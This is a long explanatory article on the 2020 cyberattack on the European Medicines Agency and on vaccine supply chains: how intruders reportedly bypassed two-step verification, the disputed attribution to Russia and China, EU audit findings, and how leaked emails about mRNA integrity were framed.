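# Attacks on vaccine regulators and suppliers, and what they suggest about AI evaluators

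## Who held vaccine secrets besides the companies that developed the vaccines?

In 2020 and 2021 hackers attacked many of the organisations that regulated or supplied the developers of COVID-19 vaccines. The best-known victim was the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU body in Amsterdam that assesses medicines and vaccines before they go on sale. Other victims transported vaccines, made them under contract or supplied software for the trials. These were indirect targets, meaning organisations attacked for what they hold, decide or connect to, although the product is not theirs. The developers' own defences could do little to protect them. When EMA disclosed its break-in on 9 December 2020, the German company BioNTech said in its *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) that the intruders had reached documents about its vaccine on an EMA server, without breaching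 any system at BioNTech or its partner Pfizer.

Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models also give outsiders sensitive access. Some of these outsiders are third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Others are government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Suppliers such as cloud companies may store or run the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. How relevant the vaccine attacks are to this arrangement depends first on what the vaccine developers' partners held.

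### From the laboratory to the trial

In *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (2021), the economist Chad Bown and the health policy scholar Thomas Bollyky divide vaccine making into five steps: laboratory research, clinical trials, production of the active substance and its formulation, filling of vials, and distribution. Because each step has its own fixed costs, drug companies had spent some 25 years splitting up the work and hiring other firms for parts of it. Bown and Bollyky found dozens of lesser-known companies working on six leading COVID-19 vaccines at nearly 100 sites.

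BioNTech, in Mainz, designed its vaccine early in 2020 and announced its partnership with Pfizer on 17 March. The active ingredient is messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells use these instructions to make the coronavirus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise.

The trial produced the first large body of data that outside companies handled. ICON, a Dublin company that runs clinical trials for drug makers, worked with 153 sites in the US, Europe, South Africa and Latin America, which recruited more than 44,000 participants in four months. Its staff managed documents, coordinated electronic consent in most of the countries and checked the trial data against the original patient records. They did much of this checking remotely, which requires logins to medical information. A second contractor, Signant Health, supplied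 the electronic diary that participants filled in, mostly on their own phones. Drexel LeBow's *Signant Health*, which gives the company's own account, describes more than 40,000 participants writing in 17 languages, with all their answers going to one central server. The contractors held patient information and the raw data behind the trial's results, but neither needed to know how to make the vaccine.

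### The factories

Bown and Bollyky traced the route of the early doses. A Pfizer plant in Missouri made DNA plasmids, the rings of DNA that are the template for the mRNA, and shipped them frozen to a Pfizer plant in Andover, Massachusetts, and to BioNTech in Mainz. Those two sites produced the mRNA. Andover's batches went to Michigan and Mainz's went to Puurs, Belgium. In both places, Pfizer mixed the mRNA with lipids (fats) that protect it and filled the vials.

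Most of these plants belonged to Pfizer, so fewer outside manufacturers needed the process in 2020 than the size of the later network might suggest. But some needed it from the start, including Rentschler Biopharma in Laupheim, Germany. EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) lists Rentschler beside BioNTech as a maker of the active substance (Comirnaty is the vaccine's brand name). Pfizer's lipids came from Avanti Polar Lipids in Alabama, a subsidiary of the British company Croda, and BioNTech licensed lipid technology from the Canadian firm Acuitas.

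A contract manufacturer makes, fills or packages a product for the company that developed it, and needs detailed instructions to do so. A simple drug's chemical formula may capture most of what is worth protecting, but Bown and Bollyky point out that for vaccines the production process is an equal part of the technology. The manufacturer also creates secrets of its own in batch records, which list each batch's ingredients, production conditions and test results.

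The number of organizations holding vaccine secrets grew quickly. Pfizer was already looking for contract manufacturers in May 2020, according to its *Shot of a Lifetime*. As demand grew, Siegfried, Delpharm, Sanofi, Novartis and Thermo Fisher began helping to fill vials in Europe. Moderna, the American developer of the other early mRNA vaccine, had no plant large enough for commercial production and relied on contractors from the beginning. Lonza made the vaccine substance, and Catalent and Rovi filled the vials. EMA's *OPEN Pilot* (2022), a review of the agency's work with foreign regulators, records that approved manufacturing sites for the four vaccines then in use in the EU rose from 19 to 52 during 2021.

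### The regulators

Regulators received more information about a vaccine than any single contractor had reason to see. A manufacturer has to give them its trial and laboratory results and what the American advocacy group Public Citizen calls the vaccine recipe. *A Piece of the COVID Vaccine Recipe* (Public Citizen, 2021) lists the recipe's contents as the methods of manufacture, the sources of raw materials, flow charts with the tests at each stage, batch records and master production records.

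A company normally submits all its data at once, with its formal application. For this vaccine EMA used a rolling review, in which its committee for human medicines examines data as they become available, before the company applies. The committee started on the laboratory data on 6 October 2020 and on the manufacturing data on 7 November. BioNTech applied formally on 30 November, and the committee gave its favourable opinion on 21 December. The rolling review saved time, but it also meant that sensitive material and successive drafts of the assessment accumulated at the agency for weeks. Each round of drafts went to the whole committee, a peer reviewer and a pandemic task force with members from across Europe's network of medicines regulators. A working party of specialists in biological medicines also received the manufacturing assessments.

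EMA's own drafts, and the questions in them, made the file sensitive in a second way. The assessors raised a "major objection" because they lacked proof that some production and testing sites met EU standards of good manufacturing practice. Further information from the sites and inspectors resolved the objection before the committee gave its opinion. Someone who read only the earlier papers would have seen the objection but not that it had been resolved.

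Another question concerned RNA integrity, the share of mRNA molecules that are whole. Pfizer and BioNTech planned to make the commercial doses with a different process from the trial doses, and the first batches from the new process had lower integrity. According to the assessment report, integrity rose back towards that of the trial batches after the manufacturers adjusted the volumes of two ingredients. The committee still wanted to know more about the broken molecules, but it could recommend approval because the companies had asked for a conditional marketing authorisation. EMA (2020) explains that this allows a medicine that meets an unmet need to be approved on less complete data than usual, if the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk from the missing data. The company must then supply those data by fixed deadlines, which in this case included further analysis of the mRNA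 fragments.

EMA had long exchanged information on individual products with regulators in other countries, and in December 2020 it opened its COVID-19 evaluations to experts from Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the World Health Organization. These partners received assessment reports, lists of questions, and interim and final opinions under confidentiality agreements. The EU's data protection supervisor allowed the agency to send COVID-19 documents without blacking out personal data. EMA's review of the scheme was positive but noted that such cooperation needs a reliable platform for managing and exchanging documents.

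Each batch of an authorised vaccine needs a separate clearance, called batch release. A state laboratory examines the manufacturer's production and control record and usually tests samples too, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German laboratory that did this work for the first doses. On 21 December 2020, Pfizer (2020) asked the institute to release a batch that its plant in Puurs, Belgium, had filled a month before. The request form has a column for the result of every quality test and traces the batch from Puurs back to Andover and from there to the cell bank in Missouri. The institute cleared three batches, about 4.1 million doses, the next day. It could act that quickly because it had begun testing while the manufacturer was still running its own tests (Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, 2020). Samples had therefore left the company before the vaccine had EU approval.

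### Buyers, customs and carriers

The European Commission bought vaccines on behalf of the member states. According to BioNTech (2020), it agreed in November 2020 to buy 200 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, with an option on 100 million more, and it also decided how to distribute them. One team negotiated such contracts and a separate steering board approved them before signature (Council of the EU, 2022), so at least two groups of officials knew the terms.

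The Commission's purchasing contract contained confidential quality standards for the vaccine as well as quantities and delivery terms. After the Italian broadcaster RAI published the contract in April 2021, Public Citizen found in it a list of quality tests with their pass marks, including a requirement that at least 50 per cent of the RNA be intact. EMA had published the names of the tests without the pass marks, and the US Food and Drug Administration had released a heavily redacted list. According to Public Citizen, the US Department of Defense and a federal biomedical agency also had access to the companies' manufacturing data through their development contracts.

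Customs offices know what crosses a border, how much of it, and where it is going. Even their published totals can be informative. Bown and Bollyky used British trade statistics to support a press report that a plant in England supplied the lipids for Pfizer's factory in Belgium. The Financial Times later reported that the Commission had held back from restricting exports of the AstraZeneca vaccine in early 2021 because of this dependence. A foreign government would learn much more from individual customs declarations, which name the sender and recipient.

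The last group to hold secrets was the firms in the cold chain, the refrigerated storage and transport that keeps a vaccine usable from factory to clinic. Before it was put into vials, the mRNA had to stay between −15 and −25°C, and it travelled in insulated containers within a set time. The finished vials had to remain frozen until shortly before use. Carriers and makers of cooling equipment therefore don't need the vaccine's recipe, but a carrier needs to know the route, the schedule and the temperature limits, and an equipment maker knows how its equipment works and often who has bought it.

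### How attackers get in

A break-in at such an organisation often begins with an email. In spear-phishing, the attacker writes a deceptive message for specific people, perhaps in the name of a supplier they already deal with, to get their passwords or have them run harmful software. Credential harvesting is the collection of usernames and passwords for later use, which may be weeks away. One way to do this is to send a message that links to a fake login page, which records what people type.

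The usual defence against a stolen password is two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password, but not one who also obtains the code or registers their own phone.

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, often with an added threat to publish stolen data. Its users mostly want money, whereas a spy would prefer that nobody notice the intrusion. From the outside, the two can be hard to tell apart in the first days, which is one reason attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, takes time. Investigators compare the software, servers and choice of victims with earlier cases, and governments may add secret intelligence. They often publish the conclusion with only part of the evidence, so outsiders must decide how far to trust the accuser. Such accusations were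 already part of the vaccine race by the time of the EMA breach. Kemp and Hennop (2020) recalled in *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* that Britain had made one against Russian hackers in July 2020.

### Three kinds of harm

Loss of secrecy is the most familiar harm, and how bad it is depends on what leaks. Patients have an obvious interest in the privacy of their records, but the case for keeping the vaccine recipe secret is more contested. Public Citizen wanted governments to release it and compensate the companies, so that manufacturers in poorer countries could produce mRNA vaccines too.

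An intruder might change records in a trial database or laboratory, so that doctors and regulators base decisions on false data, or might copy genuine documents, alter the copies and publish them. In the second case, the originals stay intact and the regulator's decision is sound, but the public gets a false account of it. Good backups help against the first kind of alteration but do very little against the second.

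Loss of service means that an organisation cannot do its work. The vaccine supply had little slack to absorb such a loss in the winter of 2020. Bown and Bollyky report that Pfizer was recycling scarce filters, and BioNTech's chief executive, Uğur Şahin, said in January 2021 that no suitable factories were standing idle. If one plant had stopped, it would have been hard to replace its output elsewhere.

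The harm most to be feared differs from one holder to the next:

| Organisation | What it held | Most serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trial contractors | Patient data, diaries, trial results | Alteration, because approval rests on these records; loss of secrecy for the participants |
| Contract manufacturers | Process instructions, batch records | Loss of service, because idle lines mean fewer doses |
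| Regulators | The full submission, their own objections, exchanges with other regulators | Loss of secrecy, then alteration of the stolen copies |
| Procurement and customs offices | Quantities, destinations, some test limits | Loss of secrecy about supply and bargaining positions |
| Cold-chain firms | Routes, schedules, equipment details | Loss of service, because doses spoil |

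## How was the European Medicines Agency broken into, and by whom?

By late November 2020, EMA held the laboratory and manufacturing data for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and its own unfinished assessment of them. On 9 December it announced a cyberattack. In later updates it confirmed that intruders had accessed companies' documents, but it did not explain how they got in or who they were. Most of what outsiders know about either comes from German and Dutch journalists, who cited anonymous sources.

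### What the agency disclosed

In a brief first announcement, EMA said it had suffered a cyberattack and was investigating it with law enforcement. DW's *EU health body hit by cyberattack* (2020) noted that the agency did not say what had been targeted or when, though BioNTech identified the target the same day. On 10 December EMA's director, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee that the attack had taken place "over the last couple of weeks" and would not delay the vaccines, SecurityWeek reported. By then the Dutch police had brought in their Team High Tech Crime, according to the Dutch healthcare news site Skipr.

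The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave more detail in a series of short notices, *Cyberattack on EMA*. In the first, it confirmed that the intruders had gained access to "a limited number of documents belonging to third parties" and said it was informing the companies concerned. In the second, it added that it had hired an outside security firm to help with the investigation and with new security measures. Moderna was also affected. *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* (Oakes, 2021) reports a statement of 14 December in which the company said the intruders had seen documents from its pre-submission discussions with EMA about its vaccine. Both Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership said the breach had not exposed the identities of trial participants.

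The most informative notice appeared on 22 December, the day after the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Reuters' *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application* (2020) gives the date, which the notice omits. The agency said that the breach had affected a single IT application, which it did not name, and that the intruders had mainly been after data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. It had told the companies identified so far and would tell others if the investigation found more.

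On 12 January 2021 the European Medicines Agency reported that some of the stolen documents were online. It was still notifying people and organisations whose documents or personal data the intruders might have seen. On 25 January it added that the perpetrators had changed how some of the material was presented.

*Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, wrongly says that EMA informed Pfizer and BioNTech only after the altered documents had leaked. EMA told BioNTech about the breach on 9 December, and BioNTech published a statement that day, more than a month before EMA reported the leak. The continuing notices in January may have caused the confusion.

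The actual delay was shorter. The German journalists Flade and Tanriverdi (2020) reported in *Cyberattacke auf die EMA* that EMA had noticed the intrusion on 1 December, so BioNTech waited eight days for the news. During that time it could not check whether the stolen documents could help an attacker target its own systems or its suppliers. EMA did not answer the journalists' question about why it took so long, and BioNTech declined to comment further.

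### From a false email to a working login

On 6 March 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a much fuller account of the break-in, citing sources close to the investigation. CCDCOE's summary draws on both that article and a Reuters story about it, with a footnote for each step.

According to de Volkskrant, the attackers began with spear-phishing, sending selected EMA employees emails that appeared to come from colleagues. CCDCOE, citing Reuters, says that when the employees fell for the emails, the emails installed malicious software on their machines, which let the attackers intercept email traffic.

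The attackers could now read mail, but two-step verification still protected the internal network. According to De Volkskrant's sources, they got past it by intercepting an emailed zip file that contained a token for a new user. EMA employees used such tokens to link an app on their own device to their account, and the app then generated the code for the second step of the login. The attackers reportedly linked their own device to the new user's account instead, which let them generate valid codes.

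If this is right, the attackers could generate the codes themselves instead of breaking them. An app of this kind typically calculates its codes from a secret it shares with the organisation's server, so anyone who obtains that secret when the account is set up can calculate the same codes. EMA apparently sent the means of creating the codes by email, which the attackers were already reading. A new user was also a convenient target, because they probably had no registered phone that would suddenly stop working and arouse suspicion.

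The attackers would normally have needed the new user's password as well, and CCDCOE does not explain how they got it. They could have found it in the intercepted mail or collected it through the first round of phishing.

The Dutch broadcaster NOS had already spoken to a source about the break-in in December. DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* summarized that reporting and noted that the intruders had bypassed two-step verification, but that it was unclear how. The stolen token would explain how they did it. However, NOS and de Volkskrant may have been talking to people in the same investigation, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had found the evidence separately.

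CCDCOE, again drawing on Reuters, says the attackers then hid their IP addresses, which identify a device's internet connection, and logged in unnoticed for more than a month. If EMA shut them out soon after noticing them on 1 December, they must have got in by about the end of October. They would then have had access when the committee began to examine the manufacturing data on 7 November, and during the weeks when the assessors circulated their drafts and objections.

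Cooke's "couple of weeks" is hard to reconcile with access lasting a month or more. But Cooke spoke only nine days after the discovery, when the investigators may not yet have traced the first login. The leaked documents date from the second half of November, so an intruder with either length of access could have taken them.

### A login in the middle of the night

Flade and Tanriverdi, who worked for the German public broadcasters WDR and BR, had explained in mid-December how EMA caught the intruders. By then Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had received the Dutch investigators' findings. In the early hours of 1 December, someone used an EMA employee's account to open Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls what each user of a network is allowed to do. The unusual hour set off an alarm. When colleagues asked the employee about it the next day, they realised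 that somebody else had been using the account.

The employee was working from home at the time, and the attackers apparently entered through the employee's computer. De Volkskrant's report focuses on how they registered a device of their own with a new user's token. Both reports could be true. The home worker and the new user might be the same person, or the attackers might have used one account to get into the network and another to move around in it. No public source settles this, so the sequence of events remains uncertain.

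A larger disagreement is about how far the intruders got. Flade and Tanriverdi reported that further checks suggested the intruders had penetrated large parts of the system and could see a great deal of data, including information on the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines. Five days later, EMA said the breach was limited to one application.

The agency's finding deserves weight because it had more time to investigate and its security contractor's help. It may also have been describing where the documents were taken from, while the journalists' sources were describing everything the intruders could reach. But Flade and Tanriverdi also reported that EMA apparently did not keep comprehensive records of who had accessed what. This was partly why, after a first investigation report on 10 December, it was still unknown exactly which data the hackers had seen. When such records are incomplete,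 finding no trace of an intruder in a system is weak evidence that the intruder was never there.

In its notice of 25 January, the European Medicines Agency said that the leaked material combined data from different users and included screenshots of several folders and mailboxes. A single application could account for that if it was the email system or a program for sharing documents, so the phrase "one IT application" doesn't imply that the breach was confined to a small part of the agency.

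### Why suspicion fell on Russia and China

By 17 December, the Dutch security authorities were working on the assumption that the attackers acted for a foreign intelligence service or military, according to Flade and Tanriverdi. The method and the malware suggested this, but it was unclear which state was involved. In January, DW reported that NOS's unnamed source also blamed a foreign intelligence service.

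De Volkskrant reported that Chinese spies broke into EMA in the first half of 2020, after hacking a German university's systems, and that a Russian intelligence agency did so later that year. Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator* summarises this chronology correctly and links the Russians to the stolen second login step and the month of access. Engadget contradicts itself, placing both attacks in December and then the Chinese one in the first half of the year. The timing matters because EMA's disclosure of 9 December makes sense only as a description of the second intrusion. The agency's notices do not mention an earlier one.

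If de Volkskrant's sources were right, the Chinese spies took an indirect route to companies' secrets, attacking a university to reach the regulator that held them. By the newspaper's timeline, the Russian intruders were already inside the regulator when the German federal police warned, in an internal paper at the end of November, about state-directed attacks on vaccine developers and manufacturers. The head of the German information security office said the manufacturers were well prepared.

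De Volkskrant's sources said that the Russians were less interested in the science of the vaccine than in which countries were buying it, and how much. CCDCOE suggests that Russia could have used this information later to sell its own vaccines. The sources' claim is slightly odd, because the European Commission negotiated the purchases, not EMA, though EMA's correspondence with the Commission and the companies could still have contained quantities and destinations. In December, NOS's source had described a different interest, in the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research. The spies may well have wanted all of it, but intentions are hard to observe from outside, and both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

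The claim that a state was responsible is better supported than the claim that the state was Russia. Several news organisations reported that a state was behind the attack, and at least one gave a technical basis for this, though none published the evidence. The public basis for naming Russia and China is de Volkskrant's sources. Reuters and the many other outlets that repeated the story attributed it to the newspaper, so their reports don't corroborate it.

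The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, written around the end of January 2021, was more cautious. It said that the hackers could not be identified with certainty, though the police investigation might identify them. It still said that the operation looked like the work of a state, because money did not seem to be the aim, or at least not the only one, and states do try to discredit public authorities. Press speculation had pointed to Russia because the documents appeared on a Russian website, among other places.

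The location of the leak is poor evidence of who was responsible, because people of any nationality can post on a Russian forum. The argument from motive is better, but it assumes that the people who stole the documents also published them. EMA made the same assumption when it wrote that "the perpetrators" had added titles to the material. The assumption is reasonable, since the thieves were the first to have the files, but they could have passed them on, and a service that wanted purchasing data would not need to publish anything. Even firm proof that Russian intelligence entered EMA's network would leave some doubt about who released the documents.

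Neither government gave a detailed answer to the accusation. According to The Health Master's *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, a repost of the Reuters story, the Russian foreign ministry did not immediately reply to a request for comment and its Chinese counterpart was not immediately available. Moscow had repeatedly denied Western accusations of hacking, and Beijing had said that it opposed all cyberattacks and cracked down on them. These general denials predate the article and do not address the evidence about EMA.

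### An investigation without a public result

EMA did not confirm de Volkskrant's account. Its spokesperson, Monika Benstetter, said in March 2021 that the agency was cooperating with a criminal investigation, according to Gizmodo. It remains unclear whether the police later identified any suspects.

Later official documents give only indirect clues about who was responsible. The EU's auditors discussed the attack in 2022 without naming a culprit. In February 2024 the Dutch intelligence services accused Chinese state-backed hackers of entering a Dutch military network. GigaLaw's *Dutch Intelligence Agencies Say Chinese Spies Accessed Military Network* notes that this was the first time the Netherlands had publicly attributed cyber espionage to China, so the Dutch government had not publicly blamed China for the EMA intrusion in the three years after de Volkskrant did.

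The same reasoning does not work for Russia, and it does not show what the Dutch services believed in private. Governments often keep an attribution secret to protect their sources or for diplomatic reasons, so the authorities' silence is no reason to reject the newspaper's account. But the public has no official statement to check that account against.

### Were EMA's weaknesses unusual?

The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) concluded that EU bodies, as a group, were not prepared for the threats they faced. The auditors surveyed 65 bodies, all of which replied, and examined seven of them more closely.

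Only 38 of the 65 bodies, or 58 per cent, had an IT security strategy or plan approved by their board or senior management. Decentralised agencies, which include EMA, were among the groups with the lowest shares. Without such approval, the auditors warned, an organisation's leaders may not know about security problems or may give them too little priority. Sixty per cent of the bodies had no independent chief information security officer or equivalent. In small and medium-sized bodies, the person in that role often worked inside the IT department and so had less freedom to press for security when it conflicted with other work.

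Several of the auditors' other findings resemble the reported events at EMA. Staff were working from home because of the pandemic, and remote access was one of the most common ways for advanced attackers to get into EU bodies. Some of the bodies did not run regular phishing exercises. Their encrypted email systems were not fully compatible, which is a problem for agencies that exchange sensitive drafts every day. Of the seven bodies the auditors examined more closely, only two had assessed the risks to their entire IT environment, and most had assessed only their most important systems.

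The auditors reported that "significant incidents", which are neither basic nor repetitive and can take weeks or months to investigate, rose more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. At least 22 EU bodies had suffered one in the previous two years. The auditors gave EMA as their example and described the leak as "designed to undermine trust in vaccines". EMA had written only that the changes "could undermine" trust. The auditors attributed an intention to the attackers but added no evidence for it.

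These figures show that EMA belonged to a poorly protected group, but not what went wrong at EMA itself. EMA was not one of the seven bodies the auditors examined more closely, the survey relied on self-assessments, and the audit covered preparation and detection but left out most of incident response. A body could also have an approved strategy and an independent security chief and still send a login token by email.

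Until then, each EU body had set its own security requirements. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the 2016 directive on network and information systems, did not apply to them. The auditors asked for common binding rules and more money for CERT-EU, the team that helps EU bodies respond to attacks. The Commission had announced a plan for such rules in July 2020, five months before EMA disclosed the breach, so the attack strengthened the case for a law that was already planned.

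That law is Regulation 2023/2841, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in December 2023. It entered into force on 7 January 2024. Its main duties required EU bodies to set up a framework for managing cybersecurity risks by April 2025, assess how mature their security was by July, put protective measures in place by September, and have top management approve a cybersecurity plan by 8 January 2026. All of these duties therefore apply in December 2026, though some agencies may not have met them.

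The regulation responds to some of the auditors' complaints. Every body must appoint a cybersecurity officer, and top management is responsible for overseeing cybersecurity. A body that suffers a significant incident must send CERT-EU an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The regulation also calls for two-step verification as the norm. EMA already used it when it was broken into in 2020, so how an organisation issues and replaces login tokens deserves as much attention as whether it has them.

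## What did the leaked documents say, and how had they been altered?

The stolen files began to appear online on 30 December 2020, nine days after EMA's committee recommended the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Most date from the second half of November, when the assessors still had serious questions about the vaccine's manufacture and the European Commission wanted a quick decision. In January EMA announced that the perpetrators had manipulated some of the emails. EMA described the manipulation in two statements, ten days apart, and the second description was much milder than the first.

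### The release

The Italian security company Yarix traced the leak to two forum posts, and Sanità Digitale, an Italian site on health technology, published Yarix's findings. The first post appeared on a Russian-language forum at 15:25 on 30 December. The second appeared at 19:30 on another underground forum, with a link to the first and the title "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!" Both posters had opened accounts only to post this material. *Documents Relating to Covid-19 Vaccine of European Medicines Agency Allegedly Leaked* (2020), published by the security company Cyble on 31 December, also describes a post on a Russian-speaking forum from a newly created profile.

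Administrators of the second forum removed its post. The Russian-language post also disappeared, but later returned to the dark web, which ordinary search engines do not index, with new links and files. This may be why sources give different dates for the leak. Vumetric's *Hackers leaked altered Pfizer data to sabotage trust in vaccines* (2021), a digest of reporting by the technology site BleepingComputer, describes several people offering the files on hacker forums on 31 December. *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) dates their appearance to 13 January, on the English-language marketplace RaidForums and the Russian marketplace RuTor. Cyble had examined leaked files two weeks before that, so the January posts were probably copies.

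*The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, reports that academics and several journalists, including some at the journal, also received copies of the files from anonymous email accounts. Most attempts to get a reply failed, and none of the senders gave a name.

Published counts of the leaked material differ. Yarix downloaded a 33.4-megabyte archive with 50 files in five folders, whereas The BMJ puts the total at more than 40 megabytes. The Dutch Ministry of Health, summarising the Dutch investigative platform Follow the Money, counted about 20 documents with some 900 pages. Patnaik and Hordijk also give nearly 900 pages, but they describe the 20 or so items as email exchanges, which came with reports and memos. Yarix measured a zip file, so compression may explain part of the difference in size. The new files in the reposted version may explain more, and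 they also mean that two journalists who had "the leak" did not necessarily have the same documents.

The files included emails by EMA's top managers, confidential reports by its scientists, peer reviewers' comments, meeting minutes, and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. Yarix also found screenshots and PDFs that referred to Eudralink, a portal that EMA staff use for secure communication. Eudralink may therefore be the "one IT application" that EMA said the intruders had breached, though someone reading staff mailboxes could also have found references to it.

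### What EMA meant by "manipulated"

On 15 January 2021, three days after confirming the leak, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said that the published files included internal emails from November about the evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines, and that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the emails before publication. SecurityWeek's *EU Regulator* quotes the agency as saying that some emails were not in their original form or came with "comments or additions by the perpetrators". EMA did not identify the emails or the additions.

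On 25 January the European Medicines Agency wrote that "individual emails are authentic", but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles. The agency said that not all the documents were in their complete, original form, and that some might have been "taken out of context".

Changes like these can mislead even if the wording of every email is accurate. If two messages from different mailboxes appear together in a screenshot, a reader may assume one answers the other. A worried question looks more serious when the reply is missing. EMA gave no example of either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the perpetrators arranged the emails to deceive or just found screenshots a convenient way to publish them.

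The added titles are easier to judge, if EMA meant the ones that reporters saw. Patnaik and Hordijk found the material under the names "BIG DATA SCAM of Pfizer's vaccines" and "Astonishing fraud Evil Pfizer!!" These don't read like the words of a European regulator. They are good evidence of hostility, and Yarix was certain that the leak was meant to damage the reputations of EMA and Pfizer. A sober heading in the agency's own style above a group of emails would have been more deceptive, and EMA's wording could also refer to headings of that kind.

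The second statement shows that EMA had looked closely at the leak and recognised real emails in it. It does not show that each email was complete, or that the reports and presentations were genuine. It also does not rule out a changed word or number inside an email, because EMA had mentioned "additions" on 15 January and did not withdraw the remark. But such a change is unlikely, because EMA had the originals and did not mention a forged sentence when it listed what the perpetrators had done, although one would have been the strongest support for its charge of manipulation.

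By then officials had already used the word "manipulated" to answer journalists. On 15 January, when Patnaik and Hordijk's team published a first story in Business Insider Germany, an EMA spokesperson said the agency "would not verify" stolen documents. The European Commission answered the team's questions about political pressure and called a press conference an hour later. Its spokesperson, Stefan De Keersmaecker, cited EMA's new statement and urged "utmost care" with documents that seemed to have been manipulated. Yet EMA acknowledged in its answers to the team that the leaked emails reflected discussions that had taken place.

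Follow the Money complained that EMA's press office was reluctant and inconsistent when journalists asked how the documents had been manipulated. According to the Dutch Ministry of Health's summary, Follow the Money also reported that EMA refused to show any evidence of manipulation, citing the police investigation. EMA had promised to share information only as far as its duty to that investigation allowed.

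A criminal investigation is a good reason not to disclose how the intruders got in, but a weaker reason not to describe the alterations, since the perpetrators already knew what they had altered. EMA may also have been unable to prove that an email was incomplete without publishing more of the original, and so releasing confidential material itself. It could still have listed the added titles. Because it did not, outsiders could not tell whether its warning was fair or an attempt to play down embarrassing emails.

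### The fall in RNA integrity

The leaked emails about RNA integrity are the easiest to check, because EMA later published its own account of the problem. RNA integrity, the share of mRNA molecules that are whole, matters because a cell may be unable to make the full spike protein from a damaged strand. Daan Crommelin, a professor of biopharmaceutics whom The BMJ consulted, had written with colleagues that even minor damage anywhere along a strand can have this effect.

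On 23 November a high-ranking EMA official listed the problems with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in an email. Integrity had fallen from around 78 per cent in the trial batches to 55 per cent in the batches for commercial production. Nobody knew the cause, and the effect on safety and efficacy was "yet to be defined". EMA sent Pfizer many questions and two "major objections", which a company must resolve before it can receive a favourable opinion. One of the two probably concerned missing proof of good manufacturing practice, an objection EMA later described in public.

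Patnaik and Hordijk quote more of the email of 23 November, in which the official wrote that the differences might or might not become "a blocking point", depending on how much they mattered for safety and efficacy. Laboratory data might settle the question, or the company might have to provide further clinical data, and it was "difficult to make any projections". Patnaik and Hordijk also give somewhat different figures from the leaked documents: 69 to 81 per cent in the trial batches, and an average of 59 per cent in the first commercial ones, with some as low as 51. The documents probably covered different sets of batches, but both sets of figures show a large drop.

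Two days later, in an email of 25 November that The BMJ also found in the leak, an official reported, citing an unnamed source in the US, that the latest batches were back at around 70 to 75 per cent. This left EMA "cautiously optimistic" that more data could resolve the issue.

EMA's *Assessment report* (2020) gives the dates of the review, and the leaked emails fit into it as follows:

| Date in 2020 | Step in the review | Leaked email |
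|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First assessment of the manufacturing data goes to the committee | Tense call with the Commission |
| 20 November | Remote inspections of two American plants begin | "Still issues" with both leading vaccines |
| 23 November | | Integrity down to 55 per cent, cause unknown |
| 24 November | Specialists in biological medicines meet | |
| 25 November | Updated assessment and list of questions go to the committee | Integrity back at 70–75 per cent |
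| 30 November | Interim opinion; BioNTech applies formally | None reported |
| 15–18 December | Inspection results arrive; the specialists meet three times and hear the company once | None reported |
| 21 December | Committee recommends approval | None reported |

Read together, the emails of 23 and 25 November look more like an ordinary review, in which assessors raise a problem and the manufacturer starts to fix it. Someone who sees only the first email and the date of approval learns that a regulator found a serious defect, did not understand it, and approved the vaccine four weeks later, which looks like a scandal. The emails were written between the first assessment and the list of questions, when assessors are supposed to write down everything that worries them. Pfizer also called the questions part of the normal regulatory process, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine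 faced EMA manufacturing concerns ahead of emergency nod*.

The leakers left the reassuring email in at least the copies that The BMJ received. Patnaik and Hordijk also found references to a level of around 75 per cent. Whether the leak looked scandalous therefore depended on which emails a reader opened or a journalist quoted, as well as on what the perpetrators had chosen to publish. The leaked emails stop in November, so they could not include the outcome.

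The BMJ wrote in March 2021 that it was unclear how the agency's concerns had been satisfied. The assessment report answers much of this by explaining why adjusting the volumes of two ingredients raised integrity again. An enzyme assembles the mRNA from four kinds of building blocks, and the manufacturers had thought they were adding more than enough of each. Further production runs and small-scale tests showed that two of the building blocks, ATP and CTP, could run short.

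The manufacturers believed that most of the fragments were strands that the enzyme had stopped building too early. Such strands should lack the tail at the end of the molecule, but early results suggested that many short molecules had both a tail and the cap at the front. EMA's assessors asked for an explanation, and the company analysed the fragments with a second method. The new results, though preliminary, supported the manufacturers' view.

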